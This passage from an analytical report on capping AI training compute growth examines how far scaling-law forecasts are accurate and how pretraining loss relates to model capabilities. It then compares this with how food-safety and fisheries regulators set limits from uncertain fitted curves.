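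A poor formula can forecast badly even when it is fitted to runs that cover a wide range of model sizes and amounts of text. Videau and colleagues also fitted their laws to an L-shaped selection, which combines the smallest models trained on many amounts of text with models of many sizes trained on little text. This cut the compute needed for the Farseer fit tenfold. On Meta's three largest runs, the Skaling law's error rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%, but the Chinchilla formula's rose from 5.2% to 14.6%. A regulator with a small budget could therefore learn a lot from cheap runs if the formula is right, but could be badly misled if it is wrong.

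### Forecast error and the gain from one step

The Chinchilla formula's 3.47% error in the compute-optimal band is larger than the loss reduction forecast for a year of growth under a 0.2 OOM cap. If the total loss falls as C^(−0.05), the slope from Kaplan and colleagues' corrected fit, the permitted 1.58× step in compute lowers the loss by about 2.3%. A 4× step lowers it by about 6.7%.

At the same slope, a 1% error in loss corresponds to a 22% error in compute. The table converts the test results in this way:

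| Test | Error in total loss | Equivalent factor in compute | Equivalent growth at 0.2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi's largest run | 0.2% | 1.04 | 1 month |
| Skaling law, all 112 runs | 0.60% | 1.13 | 3 months |
| Skaling law, compute-optimal band | 0.88% | 1.19 | 5 months |
| Chinchilla formula, all 112 runs | 2.34% | 1.59 | 1 year |
| Chinchilla formula, compute-optimal band | 3.47% | 1.98 | 18 months |

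These conversions probably understate how many years of growth an error equals at the frontier, where the loss is closer to any floor and the curve is flatter. With a slope of 0.024, the value given earlier for a loss of 2 and a floor of 1.69, one year's step lowers the loss by only 1.1%, so a 3.47% error equals about three years of growth.

A tighter cap requires a more accurate forecast, because the yearly gain is smaller while the error stays the same. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, the recent trend, a slope of 0.05 gives a yearly gain of 7.7%, more than twice the Chinchilla formula's error.

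### When errors cancel

The comparison above is too harsh in one respect. A regulator deciding on a step mostly needs the difference between two losses, today's and next year's, and an error that affects both forecasts equally drops out of the difference. If both forecasts have a typical error of s and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the difference is

s·√(2(1 − ρ))

If each forecast has an error s of 3.47% and the errors are independent, the difference between the two forecasts has an error of 4.9%. That error falls below the 2.3% gain only if the correlation between the forecast errors, ρ, is above about 0.78. At a ρ of 0.95, it is 1.1%, or about half the gain.

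How strongly the errors correlate depends on where they come from. A wrong floor shifts every forecast by the same amount, so it cancels completely when one forecast is subtracted from another. Videau and colleagues therefore fitted the formulas to differences in loss between pairs of runs and estimated the floor afterwards. On the seven distant Farseer runs, this reduced the Chinchilla formula's error from 2.5% to 0.8%, so a badly estimated floor probably caused much of the original error. The same change raised the error on Farseer runs with more text from 2.0% to 2.6%, so the floor was not the only problem.

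An error in the slope cancels only partly. Suppose the formula's forecast goes steadily from exactly right to 3.47% too high over one OOM of compute. Each 0.2 OOM step then adds 0.7% of error, so the true loss falls by about 3.0% per step instead of the 2.3% the regulator expected. Four fifths of the 3.47% error cancels, but progress is still 30% faster than planned.

The Chinchilla formula may forecast too high a loss for large, well-balanced runs, which is the more worrying direction of error for a cap. In Farseer, increasing model size and training text together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) reports that a Chinchilla baseline did overestimate the loss at the largest held-out model size, about a billion parameters.

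Errors can even add up if developers change their recipe between steps. The Chinchilla formula's errors on Farseer's runs have opposite signs at different combinations of model size and amount of text, so moving from a balanced run to one with far more text per parameter could turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Random variation between runs does not cancel either. Kaplan and colleagues put this variation at 0.02, which is 0.8% of a loss of 2.5. The difference between two such runs therefore varies by about 1.1%, or half of a year's gain.

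### How far the tests reach

The best tests extrapolate over a useful range of compute. A forecast across a factor of 300 spans about 12 years of growth at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or three and a half years at the recent trend. But a 30-year target such as Nardo's spans six orders of magnitude, which is further than even the GPT-4 forecast reached. The open tests also stop far below the frontier. Marin's finished forecasts concern runs of about 10^23 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much. These tests would not reveal a floor or a shortage of text that matters only at Grok 4's scale.

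Small models are a poorer basis for forecasts. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters, then forecasts models 2 to 20 times larger than any in the fit. The paper describes the law as transferring cleanly, but the typical forecast error is about 8%, compared with 5% on the fitted runs. An 8% error is larger than the gain from three years of compute growth at 0.2 OOM a year. The test is harder than Delphi's because the models trained on repeated text and at a wide range of ratios, but a regulator might well face such conditions.

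The most accurate forecasts come from teams that chose recipes partly for their predictability. Dial writes that Marin wanted an architecture the team was confident would scale predictably, and that departing far from its earlier designs would have lost the evidence of stability. A commercial developer trying to build the best model has less reason to be so cautious.

A successful test of a scaling law on one recipe is also little help in predicting how the next recipe will perform. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) credits Marin's first large mixture-of-experts run with a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the Delphi recipe. If that means the same loss for 6.7 times less compute, the gain equals about four years of compute growth at 0.2 OOM a year, and no fit to the Delphi runs could have forecast it. Frontier developers change recipes often and rarely publish them, so an outside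 regulator usually can't tell whether a tested law still applies.

Most of these tests also score only predictions of pretraining loss. A regulator cannot tell from a 0.2% error in predicted loss how large the error will be in a forecast of a model's ability to write software or carry out a cyberattack.

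## From loss to capability in benchmark studies and frontier models

A regulator who could forecast loss perfectly would still have to work out what a model with that loss can do. Researchers have studied this link in small open models, where they can measure loss and test scores across many training runs. Since November 2026 they can also check it in the largest models, because OpenAI and then Anthropic published loss figures. Loss predicts average scores over many tests fairly well, but it predicts scores on single tasks much less well. Newer training methods have also raised scores greatly with almost no change in loss.

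### How a test score loses the trend

Much of the research on forecasting abilities uses multiple-choice tests, because researchers can compute the score directly from a model's probabilities. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The negative logarithm of this is the same kind of quantity as pretraining loss, measured on one question.
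2. Keep only the listed answers and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks through these steps, using five families of open models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result of each step across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions after the first step but for only 40% after the second. The third step lowered the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

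The second step makes the score hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, and spreads the rest over text that doesn't answer the question. A larger model has learned that one of the listed answers should come next, and gives the correct one 30% and the tempting one 35%. The loss on the question falls from 3.9 to 1.2, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires knowing how the probability of each wrong answer changes with compute, which a scaling law for loss doesn't predict.

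Schaeffer and colleagues found that finer scoring does not restore the link between benchmark scores and compute, though it may smooth out the sudden jumps of "emergent" abilities. The Brier score, which measures how far all the model's probabilities are from the right answer, tracked compute only slightly better than the rescaled probabilities did.

Averages are easier to forecast, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the forecast for each of n tasks has a typical error of e, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

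e·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a typical error of 20 points on each of 25 tasks, the average is off by about 4 points if the errors are independent. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.2, the average is off by nearly 10 points, and adding more tasks barely reduces the error. The average is useful to a regulator who wants to know a model's general level, but much less useful to one who worries about a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, because the typical error on that ability is still 20 points.

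### Predicting in two steps

Researchers have had more success when they forecast loss first and then convert it to a benchmark score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found that the power laws used for loss cannot accurately describe task performance. They therefore fit one function to predict loss from model size and the amount of training text, and another, which can have a different shape, to predict the score from loss.

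This works best when the models are similar. Earlier work that Schaeffer and colleagues cite found that some abilities become predictable from loss only after the loss falls below a threshold. A regulator would therefore need some models below the threshold before fitting the relation between loss and ability, and by then the ability would already have appeared.

The order in which abilities appear may be more consistent across models than the amount of compute they need. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) tracked simple tasks, such as changing the form of a word or working out what a pronoun refers to, during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Across 45 pairs of models, the order in which the tasks passed a fixed accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.81. Tasks that combine several skills mostly appeared after the skills they combine.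 This could give a regulator some warning, since a model that lacks a component skill probably lacks the combined one too. But the order doesn't predict when a skill will appear, and the tasks were far simpler than anything a regulator would want to prevent.

### A small loss error on an S-shaped curve

The relation between loss and a score is often S-shaped. The score stays near zero while loss is high, climbs quickly over a narrow range and levels off near the top. A common formula for this is

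Score = 1 / (1 + e^((L − M)/w))

where L is the loss, M is the loss at which the model scores 50%, and w sets how narrow the climb is. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where a small change in loss changes the score by 1/(4w) times as much.

To see what this does to a forecast, suppose that the score climbs from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 0.10, which makes w about 0.023. The table shows what happens if the true loss turns out lower than the regulator forecast:

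| Forecast score | Score if loss is 0.02 lower | Score if loss is 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 11% | 32% |
| 50% | 71% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% | 99% |

Random variation between runs changes the loss by about 0.02, which is only 1% of a loss of 2, but even a perfect scaling law could therefore miss the score by 20 points at the midpoint. The Chinchilla formula's error on large, well-balanced runs is 3.47%, or 0.07 at this loss, so a regulator using it to forecast a score of 50% could not rule out any score from 5% to 95%.

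Forecasts look much more accurate well before scores start to climb, because nearly every model scores close to zero there. A method can therefore build a good record on a dangerous ability and then fail when models acquire it. The second row of the table is the most worrying, because a regulator might permit a training run forecast to score 5% and get a model that scores 32%.

A slow cap does help here, because it makes the climb take longer. If the total loss falls as C^(−0.05), a fall of 0.10 around a loss of 2 takes about 2.7 times the compute. That takes a little over two years at 0.2 OOM a year, and about seven months at the recent 0.7 OOM. An annual review would fall partway through the climb in the first case, but the whole climb could happen between reviews in the second.

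### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the loss series that METR analysed. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by loss and suggests basing shared limits on it.

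overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that newer models have gone below 0.8. GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%, while a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. OpenAI links the model at about 0.76 to its first groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though these changes seem small. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This is the midpoint problem again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

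Going from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window would take more than three years at the older pace in METR's fit (0.022 a year), but five or six months at the pace since February 2026 (0.156 a year). Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit, so the newer trend is based on models released over less than a year. METR now estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

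The series cannot supply the exponent that a cap needs, because it has no compute in it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release and asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could correspond to very different amounts of compute, depending on the unknown floor for OpenAI's code:

| Assumption | Compute that would produce the fall with an unchanged recipe |
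|---|---|
| Floor of 0.5, exponent 1/6 | 15× |
| No floor, exponent 0.05 | 37× |
| Floor of 0.7, exponent 1/6 | 1,800× |

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If one company's tokenizer splits the same code into 10% more tokens, and its model predicts the code equally well overall, its loss per token is about 9% lower. At a loss of 0.91, that is a difference of 0.08, or almost four years of progress at OpenAI's older pace. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look better. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character.

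OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to split text into fewer tokens, each with a higher loss. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss looks worse than it should, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 is an artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a broader doubt about the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

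### A new pace or a backlog

Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor falls by the same percentage, so the yearly fall shrinks instead of accelerating. Suppose OpenAI's compute grew fivefold a year, the industry rate, from 2022 to 2025, and that compute alone drove its loss down. To match the 2026 pace on the same curve, its compute would have had to start growing roughly 100,000-fold a year. No company has increased its compute that fast, so something besides the growth of compute along a fixed curve must have changed.

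One possibility is that pretraining methods really did start improving faster, through better algorithms, better data or a more useful mix of text. The mix matters because OpenAI measured loss on code. Newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

Another possibility is that several years of delayed gains arrived together. Mowshowitz notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later. So OpenAI could already train a model with much lower loss, but chose to build its next products on cheaper ones. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training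 compute than GPT-4.5. When OpenAI returned to larger or better base models in 2026, the chart would have shown several years of improvement within a few months.

The long-run average fits this account fairly well. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 over about four years, a fall of 6% or 7% a year. With Kaplan and colleagues' slope of 0.05, the industry's compute growth would produce a fall of 7.7% a year. The match may be partly luck, because the slope comes from web text and the chart from code. The rate over shorter periods has been far from 7.7%, at about 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025 and about 18% a year so far in 2026.

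Anthropic's figures also suggest that a backlog may be part of the explanation. The company published its loss curve on 4 December, and METR found that it also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their loss levels are not comparable.

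The accounts lead to different forecasts for the coming year. If the 2026 pace is a new trend, a model at 0.76 today would be followed by one at about 0.60 a year later. If it reflects a backlog and OpenAI returns to its long-run average, the figure would be about 0.71. A regulator who fitted a straight line to the 2026 models alone would be assuming a new trend. That assumption might still be right, since overfeed.news reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

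### Similar loss, very different abilities

The published losses also show that models with similar loss can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had nearly equal loss after pretraining, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index and o3 scores 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

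The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A version of its table that includes models up to August 2026 has 128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3, which makes the gap 18 points instead of 22. Here are those scores next to what is known about each model's loss:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Index |
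|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Close to GPT-4's | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Lower, similar to GPT-5.5's | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o's | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4's | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Similar to GPT-4.5's | 158.7 |

GPT-5.2 scores 27 points above GPT-4 at nearly the same loss. That gap would be more than four years of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores almost 10 points less.

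Open models provide a cleaner comparison, because their developers say which base model they used. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two have the same pretraining loss. V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than four weeks later, scores 139.7. An updated R1 on the same base model reached 142.0 in May 2025, a gain of nearly 9 points over V3 in five months without any new pretraining.

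These cases do not show that pretraining has stopped mattering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both models without reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 9 points higher. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, defends loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to relying on it alone. (Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on measures such as the Epoch index but almost no change in loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. The loss series also misses the benefit of letting a model reason before it answers, because that does not lower the loss.

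The later training stages also use compute, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. A cap that counts all training compute, as the EU's method does, would limit some of the gains from these stages, but a cap that counts only pretraining would not. Neither cap would count the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question, which is part of why these models score higher.

There is direct evidence about total training compute in one case, GPT-5. It scores 12 points more than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI concludes from it that OpenAI could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because scaling up later-stage training takes experiments, computing power and carefully designed data, all of which are harder for a larger and newer model, and because OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly.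 A compute growth cap would remove some of that pressure. Developers who could not train a larger model for several years would have time to do this slow work on the one they had.

### Why the capability indices show no break

The break in February 2026 produced no matching break in Epoch AI's index or the METR Capability Index, though it should have if loss mattered in a fixed way. In a note dated 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to work through a problem or try several approaches. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between these abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models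 use output tokens flexibly.

The three researchers suggest that OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from better use of output tokens before 2026 and mostly from lower loss since then, with both appearing as steady progress on the indices. METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its research reports.

For the index to keep a constant slope, gains from output tokens must have slowed at about the same time as loss began to fall faster, and by about the right amount to offset this, which would be quite a coincidence. More simply, the index may be too noisy to show a moderate break this soon. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 156.2 in early February 2026 to 162.5 in early June, or about 18 points a year compared with the long-run rate of 14. The 90% interval around each score is about 6 points wide, nearly as much as the rise itself, so progress on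 both the index and loss could have sped up somewhat without anyone being able to tell.

The timing of earlier breaks supports the view that the index and the loss respond to different things. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, separates the index by company. The slope of the best scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI's models sped up, while Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. OpenAI's index therefore sped up while its loss was flat, and did not clearly change when its loss sped up.

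Another benchmark, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, provides some evidence on output tokens. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in four capability measures, and found none in the one it built from WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained settings. If the METR researchers are right, benchmarks like WeirdML should follow loss more closely than the indices do, and progress on them should have sped up in 2026. A researcher could test this with existing models.

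Epoch AI also warns that within the same few months of 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more compute for each answer. The indices do not separate the effects of these changes.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much capability rises when loss does not. OpenAI's proposal to limit loss prompted the study, but the answer bears on compute caps as well. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights and a published base model, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The fitted formula was

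Index = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Here c is the yearly gain in the index among models with equally good base models. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about 52% of that pace was independent of loss (interval 35% to 75%).

Ivanov avoided two of the problems with OpenAI's chart by normalizing the losses so that the tokenizer does not affect them, and by using test text newer than anything the models trained on. The text came in three mixtures, of web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and the results were nearly the same for each. This is some evidence against the worry that OpenAI's curve reflects a shift towards code, although Ivanov tested other companies' models.

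The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the index, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the formula has three fitted numbers and the data cover only 19 models. Newer models usually have lower loss, which makes it hard to separate the effect of loss from the effect of date and probably accounts for much of the width of the interval. Using only one company's models changed the estimate more than the other checks did, but the estimate stayed within the error bars. Ivanov also excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the machine.

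The release date is a proxy for everything other than loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, better data for later training and longer reasoning. Open developers can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, which is cheaper than discovering the methods themselves. If a cap stopped closed models from improving, this source of progress would run out. But companies that could no longer improve through pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov does not know how well the estimate would transfer to closed models, especially under a cap, where these two effects would work in opposite directions.

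### What this implies for capability per unit of compute

Ivanov held loss fixed, but under a cap on compute growth, developers can still lower the loss with better data and algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much those have contributed. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, the better text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and the better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. They judged the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

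If the two gains multiply, they are equivalent to about 44 times as much compute over six years, or 0.27 OOM a year. This is more than the 0.2 OOM that Nardo's target would allow, but less than the 0.4 OOM a year for algorithms cited earlier. The true rate at the frontier could well be higher, because the experiments used 50 million times less compute than Grok 4 and, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, some improvements in method only help at large scale.

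These numbers allow a rough estimate of how far a cap would slow capability. Assume that the open-weight trend of 13.3 points a year consists of Ivanov's fixed-loss part and a part that comes from falling loss, and that only the second part depends on the growth of compute. The table compares a cap of 0.2 OOM a year with the recent 0.7:

| Yearly gain at fixed loss | Share of the trend that remains, if compute causes all of the fall in loss | Share that remains, if data and recipes add 0.27 OOM a year |
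|---|---|---|
| 4.8 points | 54% | 67% |
| 6.9 points | 66% | 75% |
| 9.0 points | 77% | 83% |

In the first section, the target left about three tenths of the trend in loss. For capability, it leaves between half and five sixths, even before anyone adjusts to the cap. The table assumes that the later stages of training use no compute that counts toward the cap, so its shares are too high if the rule covers reinforcement learning. It also assumes that the index rises in proportion to the effective compute behind the falling loss, which the S-shaped curves above give reason to doubt for any single ability.

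## How regulators set limits from uncertain curves in toxicology and fisheries

Regulators in other fields already set limits from fitted curves they know are uncertain. Food safety agencies use such curves to decide how much of a chemical people can safely eat each day, and US fishery managers use them to decide how many tonnes of fish boats may catch. Both use written rules for choosing among models and adding caution, and both have changed those rules after criticism.

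### The benchmark dose

To find a safe dose of a chemical, toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and compare them with an untreated group. Regulators traditionally started from the highest dose at which a study found no statistically significant harm. In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) explain that a small study misses effects a larger one would detect, so weaker evidence tends to produce a higher "safe" dose and a looser limit. In one older pesticide assessment, the data could not rule out that the supposedly safe dose gave cataracts to 29% of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy.

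Since 2009 EFSA has preferred the benchmark dose. Analysts first choose a benchmark response, which is the size of effect they care about. For yes-or-no effects such as tumours, this is usually an extra risk of 10%, where

extra risk = (π(d) − π(0)) / (1 − π(0))

Here π(d) is the share of animals affected at dose d, and π(0) is the share affected without a dose. If 20% of untreated animals develop the lesion, an extra risk of 10% means that 28% of treated animals do. Analysts fit a curve to the data and read off the dose that produces this response.

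The answer depends on the formula for the curve. EFSA uses eight formulas for yes-or-no effects, none of which describes the underlying biology. For measured quantities such as body weight, it uses each of the eight with two assumptions about how individual animals vary, which makes 16 models.

More and colleagues show how much the models can disagree in an artificial experiment with 20 animals at each of five doses: 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The true benchmark dose was about 0.23, between the two lowest doses, where the fitted curves diverged. With EFSA's older software, one formula gave a 90% interval of 0.085 to 0.121 and another gave 0.203 to 0.277. The intervals don't overlap, and only the second contains the true value.

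EFSA averages the models instead of choosing one:

1. Give every model the same probability before looking at the data.
2. Fit each model and work out a probability distribution for the benchmark dose under it.
3. Update the models' probabilities, so that those that fit better count for more.
4. Mix the distributions using these probabilities as weights, and find the dose with 5% of the mixture below it.

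That dose, the lower end of a 90% interval, normally becomes the reference point for the limit. In the artificial experiment, the averaged interval ran from 0.157 to 0.333, which includes the true benchmark dose. The lower bounds from single models ranged from 0.12 to 0.30, so an analyst who picked the wrong model could have chosen a supposedly cautious value above the true dose. The formula that had generated the data got a weight of 0.096, less than the 0.23 given to a different formula.

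Averaging models works well only if at least one of them is a good approximation. Analysts check this by comparing the best model with one that matches every group's average exactly. A study with little information usually gives a wide interval and so a lower reference point, which means weak evidence now tends to tighten the limit.

### Three limits from the same rats

The contaminant 3-MCPD, found in refined vegetable oils, shows how much modelling choices can affect a limit. In 2016 EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 0.8 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Later that year JECFA, an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies, arrived at 4 micrograms. Knutsen, Alexander and colleagues (2018) reviewed the disagreement for EFSA in *Update of the risk assessment on 3‐monochloropropane diol and its fatty acid*. Both bodies had used the same data on abnormal cell growth in the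 kidneys of male rats, but they had accepted different models and constrained the parameters differently.

EFSA then repeated the analysis with model averaging and got an interval of 0.20 to 1.95 milligrams per kilogram a day. It divided the lower bound by an uncertainty factor of 100, which allows for differences between rats and people, and among people.

| Assessment | Lower bound (mg per kg a day) | Divided by | Daily limit (µg per kg) |
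|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2016 | 0.08 | 100 | 0.8 |
| JECFA, 2016 | About 0.8 (implied by its limit) | 200 | 4 |
| EFSA, 2018 | 0.20 | 100 | 2 |

JECFA used a larger divisor because it added a factor of two for gaps in the studies of reproduction. Without that factor, the two original limits would have differed tenfold. Babies fed only on formula take in about 2.4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day on average, which is above EFSA's new limit but below JECFA's.

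EFSA made model averaging its preferred method in 2017, and in 2022 it replaced its bootstrap-based way of calculating the average with a Bayesian one. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026) found that in one small, poorly designed study the bootstrap interval depended heavily on how many times the analyst resampled the data. The Bayesian method gave stable results.

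The 2022 guidance also lists signs that the lower bound may be unusable, including an upper bound more than 50 times the lower bound and a benchmark dose less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested. More and colleagues admit that these cutoffs have no theoretical basis and that nobody has tested them systematically. They advise against choosing a larger benchmark response or adding outside information to narrow a wide interval, since this would let analysts adjust the method after seeing the result.

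### Catch limits and their buffers

In US federal fisheries, regional councils set yearly limits on the catch. Scientists first fit a population model to data on a fish stock and estimate its overfishing limit, the largest catch consistent with keeping the stock productive in the long run. The council then sets an acceptable catch below that estimate. On the west coast, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), the gap depends on two numbers. One is σ (sigma), the uncertainty in the logarithm of the overfishing limit. The other, called P*, is the probability that the acceptable catch exceeds the true limit. Together they give

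acceptable catch = estimated overfishing limit × e^(zσ)

where z is the point on a standard normal curve with probability P* below it. The council allows P* to go up to 45%, which makes z equal to −0.126. If σ is 0.5, the acceptable catch is 6.1% below the estimated limit. Under EFSA's standard of 5%, it would be 56% below.

A committee of scientists sets σ, the estimate of uncertainty, and has sole legal authority over the acceptable catch, while the council chooses P*, the risk of overfishing it will accept. The federal rules, reproduced in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), suggest that the acceptable catch should have at least an even chance of not causing overfishing. Practice varies, as the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) note in a joint staff report.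 The North Pacific council allows a P* of up to 49%, and several others use 40% or less.

The Pacific council sets limits every two years, but scientists don't reassess every stock each time. The shortspine thornyhead went from 2013 to 2023 without a full assessment. Until 2019, the buffer took no account of this delay, so an old estimate got the same buffer as a new one. The council's scientific committee also found that it had been measuring the wrong kind of error. As the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2019) heard, σ had come from how well models reconstructed past stocks, and the committee now measured how well they forecast the overfishing limit. It raised the starting value to 0.5 and made σ grow with the age of the assessment. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2019) compared the buffers at a P* of 45%:

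| Age of assessment | σ, well-studied stocks | Buffer, well-studied stocks | Buffer, stocks with less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any age, old rule | 0.36 | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| Year 1 | 0.50 | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Year 5 | 0.65 | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Year 10 | 0.84 | 10% | 19% |

(The σ values follow from the buffers and the formula.)

Sablefish, a valuable west coast species, shows the buffer's limits. For 2025 the estimated overfishing limit was 39,085 tonnes and the acceptable catch was 36,545 tonnes, a buffer of 6.5%. The draft figures for 2027 are 14,935 and 13,964 tonnes, again a buffer of 6.5%. The estimated limit fell by 62%, more than nine times the 2025 buffer. The fall may partly reflect a real decline in the fish and partly a correction of the earlier estimate. If the 2025 estimate was badly wrong, the buffer would have made little difference, and most of the protection came from the new assessment.

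Fishing groups objected to the larger buffers. The council's Groundfish Advisory Panel accepted the science but said the lower limits "fail to protect against lost potential economic and community opportunities". Between 2020 and 2025, the catch limit fell by 58% for canary rockfish and by 68% for shortspine thornyhead. The growing σ was only part of the cause. For shortspine thornyhead, the 2023 assessment made the buffer smaller but gave a much lower estimate of the overfishing limit.

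The National Marine Fisheries Service warned in 2019 that raising the maximum P* to offset the change could "erode the functional integrity" of the buffer. It preferred options such as phasing in large cuts over up to three years, which federal rules allow if the catch never exceeds the overfishing limit. The 2025 joint staff report nevertheless put a maximum of 49.9% up for discussion. With σ at 0.5, that would leave a buffer of about 0.1%. The maximum was still 45% in April 2026.

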